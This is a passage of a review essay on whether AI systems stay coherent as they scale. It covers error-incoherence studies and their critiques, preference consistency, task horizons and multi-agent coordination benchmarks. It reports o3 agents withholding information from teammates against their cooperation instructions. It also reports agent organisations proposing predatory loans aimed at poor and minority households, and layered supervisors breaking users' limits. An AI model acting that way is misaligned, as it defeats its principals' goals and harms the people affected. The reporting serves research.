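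*The Recursive Coherence Principle* (Williams, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that larger models, more data and longer contexts cannot keep a growing system coherent unless it has a special architecture. Williams treats each part of a system as reasoning within its own "conceptual space", a network of concepts connected by reasoning steps. Williams argues that the system can stay coherent only if a higher-level operation maps these spaces into a shared one. That operation must take the form of Williams's Functional Model of Intelligence, which has six internal functions: evaluation, modelling, stability, adaptation, decomposition and bridging.

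The proof starts by assuming that the parts have no concepts in common, so a reasoning step in one part cannot follow a step in another until something translates between them. This assumption does not fit most current teams, because agents that run on the same model and write to each other in English already share many concepts. Translation still matters, though, since the two agents in the power cut understood "stable" differently.

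Williams then requires the translation to preserve every distinction that each part makes. The proof does not show that coherence requires preserving them all. For example, a manager applying the shop's rule needs two yes-or-no answers from the reviewers and can ignore whatever else they know about the software.

The proof also requires the system to check its own coherence over reasoning chains of any length. However, a system can be coherent without checking itself, and the check could come from outside, such as from a simple program that blocks any release that fails either condition. Williams cites earlier unpublished manuscripts to support the claim that the checking needs the Functional Model of Intelligence, and calls the model the "only known" architecture that can do it. That would not make it the only possible one, and Williams leaves to future work whether others could satisfy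 the principle. Williams therefore asserts, but does not prove, the theorem's claim that a coherent system must use this model.

The other half of the theorem is that a system with this architecture will stay coherent. The proof assumes functions that can detect and repair any incoherence, which is nearly the conclusion. The supporting cases are also weak evidence about AI. One is a development programme that decision-makers rejected although it promised 750 times more impact per dollar than the alternatives, and another is political polarisation that worsened as people received more information. Williams explains both after the fact as the result of missing functions, and has yet to apply the diagnostics to current AI systems or build the model in software, both of which are listed as future work.

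Scale does not always require this architecture. Voting on independent premises gives consistent answers for any number of agents who understand the same questions, and needs only a vote count and a rule for deriving the conclusion. The formal results show that a system can fragment without bad parts or conflicting goals, but they do not show that growth makes this inevitable. Designers can avoid the reviewers' contradiction if they are willing to override some votes, trust one agent or leave some questions undecided.

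## Do single models become less coherent as they grow and work for longer?

Every agent in a team runs on a model that can itself be inconsistent. If larger models were less consistent than smaller ones, or if models became less consistent the longer they worked, better models alone would not keep a large system coherent.

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that greater intelligence tends to come with less coherent behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein was questioning the fear that a superintelligent AI would relentlessly pursue one wrong goal, which depends on the assumption that intelligence makes behaviour more consistent.

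Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six others by coherence, all without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

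This is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have rated smarter entities as less coherent only because those entities' aims are harder to understand. The instructions combined having a single fixed goal with not undermining oneself, but a large company can have many goals without undermining any of them. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that organisations might be more coherent than the people in them, because their internal rules direct many people towards one end. If so, a well-organised team of models might be more coherent than any of its members.

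### How to measure error-incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, measured incoherence instead of relying on opinions. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. With squared error, the total is bias² plus variance, and error-incoherence is variance divided by the total.

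Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. The right answer counts as 1 for A and 0 for the others, and the model's answer counts as 1 for the option it picks and 0 for the others. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the two across the options, so a correct answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2 (1 for missing A and 1 for picking another option).

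| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| All four equally often | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the average answer assigns 1/3 to each wrong option and 0 to A. It is off by 1 on A and by 1/3 on each of the others, so bias² is 1 + 3 × 1/9, or 4/3. Each individual answer has a squared error of 2, so the variance is 2 − 4/3, or 2/3.

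The model in the last row is right far more often than the others, and it has less variance than the two models that guess. But it has the highest error-incoherence, because almost none of its remaining error comes from a consistent mistake. A model can therefore become more reliable while its error-incoherence rises.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and harder tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. These 2025 reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tests included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Most tests used at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers ran each question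 three times with each of ten prompts containing different worked examples, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions tend to need more reasoning, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. On GPQA, attempts longer than the model's median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but similar accuracy. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions.

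A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra room may help models go back and correct mistakes. When an attempt runs long without a larger budget, the model may instead be struggling.

Model size had no consistent effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance on MMLU. On questions that needed little reasoning, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. The opposite happened on the questions that needed the most reasoning. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar split between easy and hard questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest MMLU questions.

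In a more artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests the networks learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. But the networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one task. The largest network also had only about five million weights, far fewer than any commercial language model.

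Ensembling, or combining several answers to the same question, made errors more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that guesses evenly among all four options, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.75 to about 0.19 and error-incoherence from 1/2 to 1/5, but the average would still contain no information about which option is right.

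Ensembling also works only when a system can make several attempts before it acts. The online shop could have its manager write ten release plans and compare them, but it could delete its standby servers only once.

### What the results leave open

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, objects to the word "incoherence". It points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent on this measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't rule out that a capable model will consistently pursue a harmful goal.

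The critique also argues that the paper's abstract gave too much weight to cases where larger models did worse. In most of the experiments on size, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Among the imitation optimisers, the small networks' bias reflected a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

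One of the authors agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related, neither of which the paper had studied. The authors then replaced "incoherence", the term used in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, with "error-incoherence" in a later version. Their blog post, which had said that scale does not imply "supercoherence", now says only that scale does not imply more coherent errors. It also acknowledges that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

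The authors kept their main conclusions and still predict that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In a further reply, one of them argued that developers try to reduce total error but do little to influence how it divides between bias and variance, so greater capability need not make the remaining errors consistent. This is a fair answer to the claim that useful AI must have consistent errors, but it does not establish which kind of error will dominate in much more capable systems.

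Another critic on LessWrong accepted that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors, but argued that the experiments do not show why. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case, longer attempts would give more varied answers whichever model made them, and the questions would explain the result. An unusually long attempt would still be a useful warning sign for anyone supervising an agent, but it would not show that working for longer makes a model lose coherence.

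Even a perfect measure of variation between runs would not measure conflict between subsystems. The retailer's stock agent and cash agent could obstruct each other in the same way every night, and their error-incoherence would be zero. A single model with no conflict among its parts could have high error-incoherence because it guesses.

### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated these experiments on 2026 models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times from two benchmarks, one with general research tasks and one that simulates customer service. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four of the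 five succeed.

All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the difference may arise simply because a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Still, the results show that an agent with a high average success rate can vary considerably between runs, which matters to a developer who needs it to do the same job correctly every day.

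*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, on reworded versions of the same questions. Larger models answered more consistently, and long reasoning also helped, though many answers still changed with the wording. This is compatible with the finding on the hardest MMLU questions, because as models get more questions right, their answers can agree more often overall even as the remaining errors become more scattered.

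Errors can also be highly repeatable when a model lacks a skill. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) found that two smaller models tended to first go wrong at the same stage of their reasoning each time. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether six models that can read images, including GPT-5.4, could follow paths through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, which would be very unlikely if the models were guessing.

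### Do preferences become more consistent?

Coherence can also mean having consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for preference cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. A single ranking of outcomes also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'.

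This seems to go against the hot mess theory, but the two lines of research measure different things. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes while trying to bring one about.

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, but C over A), with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Some models strongly tended to pick the option in a certain position, regardless of its content. Leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.60. For choices between occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues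 prefer to keep the models in, since choosing by position is also inconsistent.

A stricter test gave less support to the idea that larger models are more consistent. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable. For instance, the versions might protect larger and larger parts of a forest. The researchers then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it.

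On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences passed. Most sequences rose overall, but a single small dip was enough to fail. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. However, they did not always keep that order when they compared the versions with something else.

The middle-sized model in the GPT-5.4 family was more consistent than the largest. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for the smallest model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but the rate for GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that small models may become more consistent when trained on the outputs of larger ones, but they did not test this.

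The two kinds of result can both be right. A capable model may have a stable rough ranking, which prevents most cycles, and still be unreliable about small differences. A stable ranking also doesn't necessarily guide what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings that predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing, but found no reliable effect when it used the outcomes models preferred as incentives to work harder.

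### Longer tasks

If models became incoherent whenever they worked for long, they could not finish long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here is how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

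As a rough measure of this improvement, if the chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, a model with a one-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and a model with a 27-hour horizon would have about a 2.5% chance. These are not measured failure rates, because the tasks have changed and real mistakes are not spread so evenly. But models must be making far fewer serious mistakes or recovering from many more of them.

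Time horizons do not show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. A model that completes half of the 27-hour tasks might solve the same half every time, or it might have an even chance of solving each one. The tasks also mostly involve software, where an agent can often find its own mistakes by running the program. However, METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score as well.

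Hägele and colleagues' result on reasoning length is compatible with this progress. Newer models can work much longer before they fail, but their errors may still be less consistent on tasks that take them unusually long. Developers need to know whether reliability is improving faster than the length of the jobs people assign. If customers respond to a 27-hour horizon by assigning week-long jobs, failures could remain common even though the models are much better.

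### Modules inside one model

All of this evidence comes from models' behaviour, so it reveals little about whether parts inside a model work against each other. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that different comparisons may trigger different responses in a model, but researchers cannot tell from a failed sequence of choices which parts are responsible. Training does not divide a model into labelled modules, so researchers would have to find the parts before they could test whether those parts fit together.

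This work is at an early stage, as the fractured entangled representation hypothesis shows. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) proposes that ordinary training can split one concept in a network into disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix together features that should be independent (entanglement).

Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some networks had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly selected images they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to produce the same pictures. Although the outputs were nearly identical, the networks' internal structure differed. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort several unrelated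 features at once.

This shows that a network, at least a very small one, can produce correct output despite a disorderly internal structure. It does not show that large language models have the same structure or that larger ones have more of it. A fractured concept also differs from fragmentation between subsystems, because the pieces need not have functions or standards of their own. To establish fragmentation inside a language model, researchers would have to identify parts that each perform their own function properly, show that what the parts represent or favour is incompatible, and show that reconciling them changes the model's behaviour.

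## Does coordination break down as agents are added?

A team of agents can fail even when each runs on a reliable model, because the team must also combine what its members know and do. It can lose performance because its agents have to share the work and communicate. If this loss grows faster than the benefit of extra agents, a large team will do worse than a small one, and perhaps worse than a single agent.

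Early research mostly catalogued failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarises a 2025 catalogue by Cemri and colleagues, who studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. About 42% of failures came from system design, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing context, and the rest came from poor checking or stopping too early. The teams often did barely better than single agents. Researchers have to vary team size to find out whether adding agents makes these failures worse.

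### Splitting one dataset among many agents

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an equal share of a dataset and asked the team a question about the whole. No agent could see another's share, so the agents had to communicate. The 30 tasks had exact answers, such as the largest number in the dataset or a sorted list. The researchers tested every combination of task, team size (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents), model (three openly available ones) and communication method (direct messages, broadcasts or shared files), for a total of 1,620 experiments.

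They sorted the tasks into three levels by communication complexity, a concept from a 1979 paper by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. A problem's communication complexity is the least information that separate parties must exchange to solve it when each holds only part of the input, however clever they are.

Finding the largest number needs little communication. With 100 agents, 99 can each send the largest number in their share to the last agent, which sends the answer back to all 99. The middle level includes running totals, where each agent needs the sum of everything before its own share. The agents can pass a subtotal down a line in 99 messages, but each agent has to wait for the one before it.

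Sorting needs far more communication, because any number might belong anywhere in the final list, so any agent may need data from any other. For N agents, the communication grows at a rate between N log N and N². Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies it by between 20 and 100, compared with about 10 for the two easier levels.

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the strongest of the three models. The table shows the percentage of its agents that submitted exactly the right answer.

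| Type of task | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results, such as the largest number | 85.0 | 72.0 | 68.7 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 40.6 |
| Exchanging with neighbours, such as running totals | 61.7 | 55.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| Exchanging with everyone, such as sorting | 36.2 | 17.2 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Coordination does not explain the whole decline. Every added agent brought its own share of data, so the 100-agent problems were 50 times as large as the two-agent ones. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent and calculated a relative coordination cost:

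cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

These results are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On the smallest version of the easiest tasks, a single agent succeeded 96.7% of the time and a team of two 82.0%, a relative drop of 15%. On the largest version, a single agent succeeded 20.0% of the time and a team of 100 10.0%, a relative drop of 50%. On the hardest tasks, the relative drop was 49% with two agents, 85% with ten and 100% with 50 or more.

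Much of the fall came from the growing amount of data, since the single agent declined too. Developers split data among agents because one agent cannot handle it all, but in these tests the teams did worse at every size than an overloaded single agent.

The exact performance losses are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The success rates used to calculate them average about 62% for two-agent teams, but the paper's summary gives 34% for the same model and team size. The test was also stricter than many real jobs because every agent had to submit the complete answer, whereas a company that wants a sorted list needs only one agent to produce it.

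### Why a well-informed team can still be wrong

On the easiest tasks, 62.0% of the DeepSeek agents' answers were exactly right, and 88.0% were within a set tolerance of the right answer, which is how partial correctness is measured at this level. About a quarter of the answers were therefore near misses. Liu and colleagues infer that the agents together held nearly all the information they needed but could not integrate it.

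A near miss does not prove this, however. An agent that adds up 98 of 100 subtotals will come close to the right total even though it lacks some of the data. The records of about 300 runs provide more direct evidence:

- In 37% of runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent answered 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents.
- In 30%, the agents ended with different answers. In one run, 100 agents gave 12 different values for a checksum, though 86 of them agreed.
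- In 29%, agents received all the data and still calculated wrongly, such as by answering 619 instead of 620.

Some runs had more than one of these problems. The last group is the only one in which agents clearly had everything they needed. The most common problem was that agents did not realise they were still missing something.

Most agents organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. But on the hardest tasks, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader had to process more data than it could handle.

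Communication also did not keep pace with team size. The paper's figures imply that a DeepSeek agent sent an average of about 3 messages in a team of two and about 14 in a team of 20, but also about 14 in a team of 100, so most pairs of agents in the largest team never exchanged messages directly. That much contact is enough to find the largest number, but sorting requires more contact as the team grows.

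### How much the subtasks depend on one another

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on more practical work than sorting lists. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Most teams had three working agents. Each team had the same total budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent, so it could not outperform the single agent simply by using more tokens.

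The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a manager assigns the work and checks it. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a manager but also lets the workers message one another.

| Task | Single agent's score | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
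|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so a 50% loss in Minecraft means the score fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. The average change over all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, although one task showed a large gain and another a large loss.

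Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One agent could read news about regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the manager then combined their findings. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so assigning those two tasks to separate agents only added messages.

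Kim and colleagues base this explanation on their reading of records of the runs, and six sets of tasks are too few to confirm it. The software and command-line results are especially uncertain because each combination covered only 20 tasks. But the Silo-Bench results also support the explanation, and that benchmark's three levels set in advance how much the agents would need from one another.

The fixed budget also put the teams at a disadvantage. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures, predicted 157 turns for a team of ten, and concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left to reason well. A developer who can pay for more tokens does not face the same limit. Anthropic's research system, which beat a single agent, was allowed to use far more tokens.

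### Whether anyone checks the results

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the records, how much extra work coordination failures create. They do not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often. Across all the tasks, independent teams failed 63% of the time, single agents 53% and centralised teams 54%. On average, a manager's checks therefore kept a team from doing much worse than a single agent, but did not make it better.

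The rate at which single agents left out facts they had already established ranged from 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. Managers also reduced contradictions from between 12.3% and 18.7% to 9.1%. In these tests, comparing the agents' work made a team more coherent than a single agent, even where the team completed no more tasks.

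Extra communication channels could undo some of this. The rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised teams, but 12.4% in hybrid teams, where workers took direction from both a manager and one another.

These managers sat only one layer above the workers, and adding more layers may not help further. In the office tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, systems with three layers of supervising agents broke the user's limits far more often than those with one. A manager may be good at noticing that two reports conflict but still leave out a prohibition when it writes the next instruction.

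Checks also have to target the right errors. In Silo-Bench, agents tried to verify their work in over 95% of runs, about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. An agent that only rechecks its addition, for example, will not find out that 72 of its teammates have yet to report.

### Performance can peak at a moderate size

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number of agents from one to eight while keeping the question and the model the same. The agents took turns in a discussion, each reading everything said so far. After three rounds, the first agent wrote the answer.

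With small models of 7 or 8 billion weights, each added agent tended to make the results worse. With models of about 70 billion weights, accuracy often rose and then fell as agents were added. The decline was steepest in subjects such as abstract algebra and formal logic, where one wrong step can invalidate the steps that follow.

A larger group also produces a longer conversation, which might itself cause mistakes. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless text so that every group's conversation had the same length. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.6% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. But the test had only 17 questions in each subject, each asked three times, so the fall from the peak is four answers out of 51. The same rise and fall appeared in several subjects, which is better evidence than any one curve. It also appeared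 with Llama 3.1 in a debate where the speaking order could change. Accuracy in abstract algebra in that debate reached 75% with four or five agents and dropped to 50% with six.

In philosophy, the Llama model's accuracy fell as the group grew, then partly recovered with eight agents. In one discussion of Aristotle, a few agents in the middle-sized groups confused two similar concepts and disrupted the reasoning. The group of eight gave a better answer without resolving the disagreement, because so many agents repeated the standard answer that it outweighed the mistake.

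Performance peaked at a much larger group size in a test where each agent had different evidence. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each GPT-4o agent a small piece of a hidden flag and let pairs of agents exchange guesses about the country. Adding agents brought in more pieces of the flag, which at first improved the results. Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, published by NTT Research, reports that groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents, stayed about level at 32 and then declined.

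In one example, agents had to identify the French flag. A group of four did not see enough to identify it, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flags both have a white stripe next to a red one. Small groups more often agreed on a wrong country, while large groups more often split into two camps, each with at least a quarter of the agents.

Part of the reason may be that the game limited communication. Each agent could remember only eight messages, and the maximum game length grew in proportion to group size, so an agent had about the same number of conversations in a group of 128 as in a group of 4. As in Silo-Bench, agents in a large group heard from a smaller share of the others. Accuracy was the average share of agents that named the right country, so a split also lowered the score, even if the larger camp was right.

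The shape of the network also affected the results. When every agent could see all the current guesses, changing only the instructions on how to weigh other agents' reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In the pairwise version, encouraging agents to rely more on others helped up to a point and then spread mistakes. Shaw notes that the peak of 16 is specific to this task, model and design. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed systems from the game.

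### When agents do not help one another

Teams can also perform worse because agents withhold information. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of one model different pieces of information and tasks that each required four pieces. Agents could ask each other for the pieces they lacked, and a public directory listed which agents had which pieces. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece, because it kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

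The best strategy was simply to ask for everything missing, send whatever others asked for and submit each task once it was ready. A program that followed this strategy completed 204 tasks with ten agents and 400 with twenty. The table shows how much of that output some of the models achieved.

| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 51% |
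| o3-mini | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 20% |
| o3 | 17% | 18% |

Six of the eight models achieved a smaller share of the maximum output with twenty agents, and the other two were already below 20%. Most of the larger teams still completed more tasks. Gemini's output rose from 161 tasks to 293, but DeepSeek-R1's stayed at a little over 80, with wide variation between runs. Yadav and colleagues report that Gemini's "pipeline efficiency" fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. That comparison is misleading because the first figure is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the second appears to be the share of the maximum output.

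To find out why teams fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time in the ten-agent version. The o3 agents reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered every request, but only 15% when a program made the requests and the agents had to answer them. The agents could do the tasks but did not share what they knew. o3 discussed withholding information or using it to bargain in 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

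These o3 agents treated the job as a negotiation, even though they were copies of one model with the same instructions. A small bonus, worth a tenth of a task for each piece an agent shared, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the best strategy doubled GPT-5-mini's output. The researchers did not repeat the automated test with twenty agents, so it does not explain why the larger teams were less efficient.

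### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models should make fewer mistakes like answering 619 instead of 620. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a team of copies of a model can beat a single copy only if the model is capable enough.

Beyond that level, more capable models do not always work together better. Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general ability was almost unrelated to the group's output, and o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini. In the Flag Game, teams of GPT-4o beat teams of the newer GPT-5.4 when agents talked in pairs, but lost to them when everyone could see every guess. In the role of a manager that saw no part of the flag and had to judge the other agents' reports, GPT-5.4 was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o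 about 48%.

Stronger models can make a group worse off when its members compete. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a game in which each agent decides whether to use a limited resource. More sophisticated agents helped or hurt the group depending on the resource's capacity relative to the number of agents. Agents that share servers or a budget could face this problem in addition to the separate problem of combining information.

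Adding agents may also help less when the model is stronger. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the software and command-line benchmarks, but in the office tasks decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 62.9%. The statistical support is also weaker than presented in the paper, because the link between a high single-agent score and a smaller benefit from more agents is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

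Kim and colleagues retested their findings on three newer models, using the web research tasks. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The relative gain was about 40% for the two Gemini models, compared with an average of at most 9% for the older models. Independent teams, which had done badly before, also beat a single agent when they used either Gemini model, but not when they used GPT-5.2.

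The original findings passed 11 of 15 checks on the newer models. The best teams still had either a manager or a debate among equals. But the formula that had correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the original cases wrongly predicted the hybrid structure for all three new models. A developer who upgrades a model therefore has to test the team again, since the best structure for the old model may not suit the new one.

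These retests used small teams on one kind of task. They show that some newer models gain more from working together. They don't show whether 100 of them could sort a list that the older ones failed to sort, let alone whether the same would hold for the thousands of agents that some developers now run together.

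## Do ethical limits survive when work is divided among agents?

A team of agents can also finish a job well while breaking ethical limits that a single copy of the same model would have respected. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one agent and to an "AI organisation", a team of agents with different roles and a common goal. They judged alignment against the developer's published specification of how its model should behave, which for Anthropic's models is Claude's constitution.

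### Twelve tasks with conflicting goals

Ten of the tasks were set in a simulated consultancy, where a client wanted a business plan and making the most money conflicted with people's wellbeing. The researchers modelled the cases on US enforcement actions, such as a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. Agents with roles such as research director, financial analyst and web-search intern emailed one another over several rounds, and a communications director wrote the proposal. For comparison, a single agent also wrote a proposal. Language models from several companies then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics.

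The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several coders. One was to build a news recommender that attracted many views but spread little misinformation. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, without spending too much. The researchers scored these programs by running them. No program could meet both of its targets.

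With Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), AI organisations generally did better on business and worse on ethics than single agents. The loan case had one of the largest gaps. A bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%, and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities who kept refinancing and paying late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed products that would improve their finances. An AI organisation proposed targeting zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and designing loans around 18-month refinancing cycles. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, the researchers' own summary, reports average scores for this case, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics for the single agent, and 0.8 and 0.35 for the organisation.

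Single agents scored higher on ethics than the organisations partly because they refused more often, and refusals earned almost full marks. Over the ten consultancy cases, single agents led by 2.92 points on the 1–7 ethics scale, and still led by 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. In a case about growing a social media app, for example, the single agents' full proposals averaged 6.53 and the organisations' averaged 3.41.

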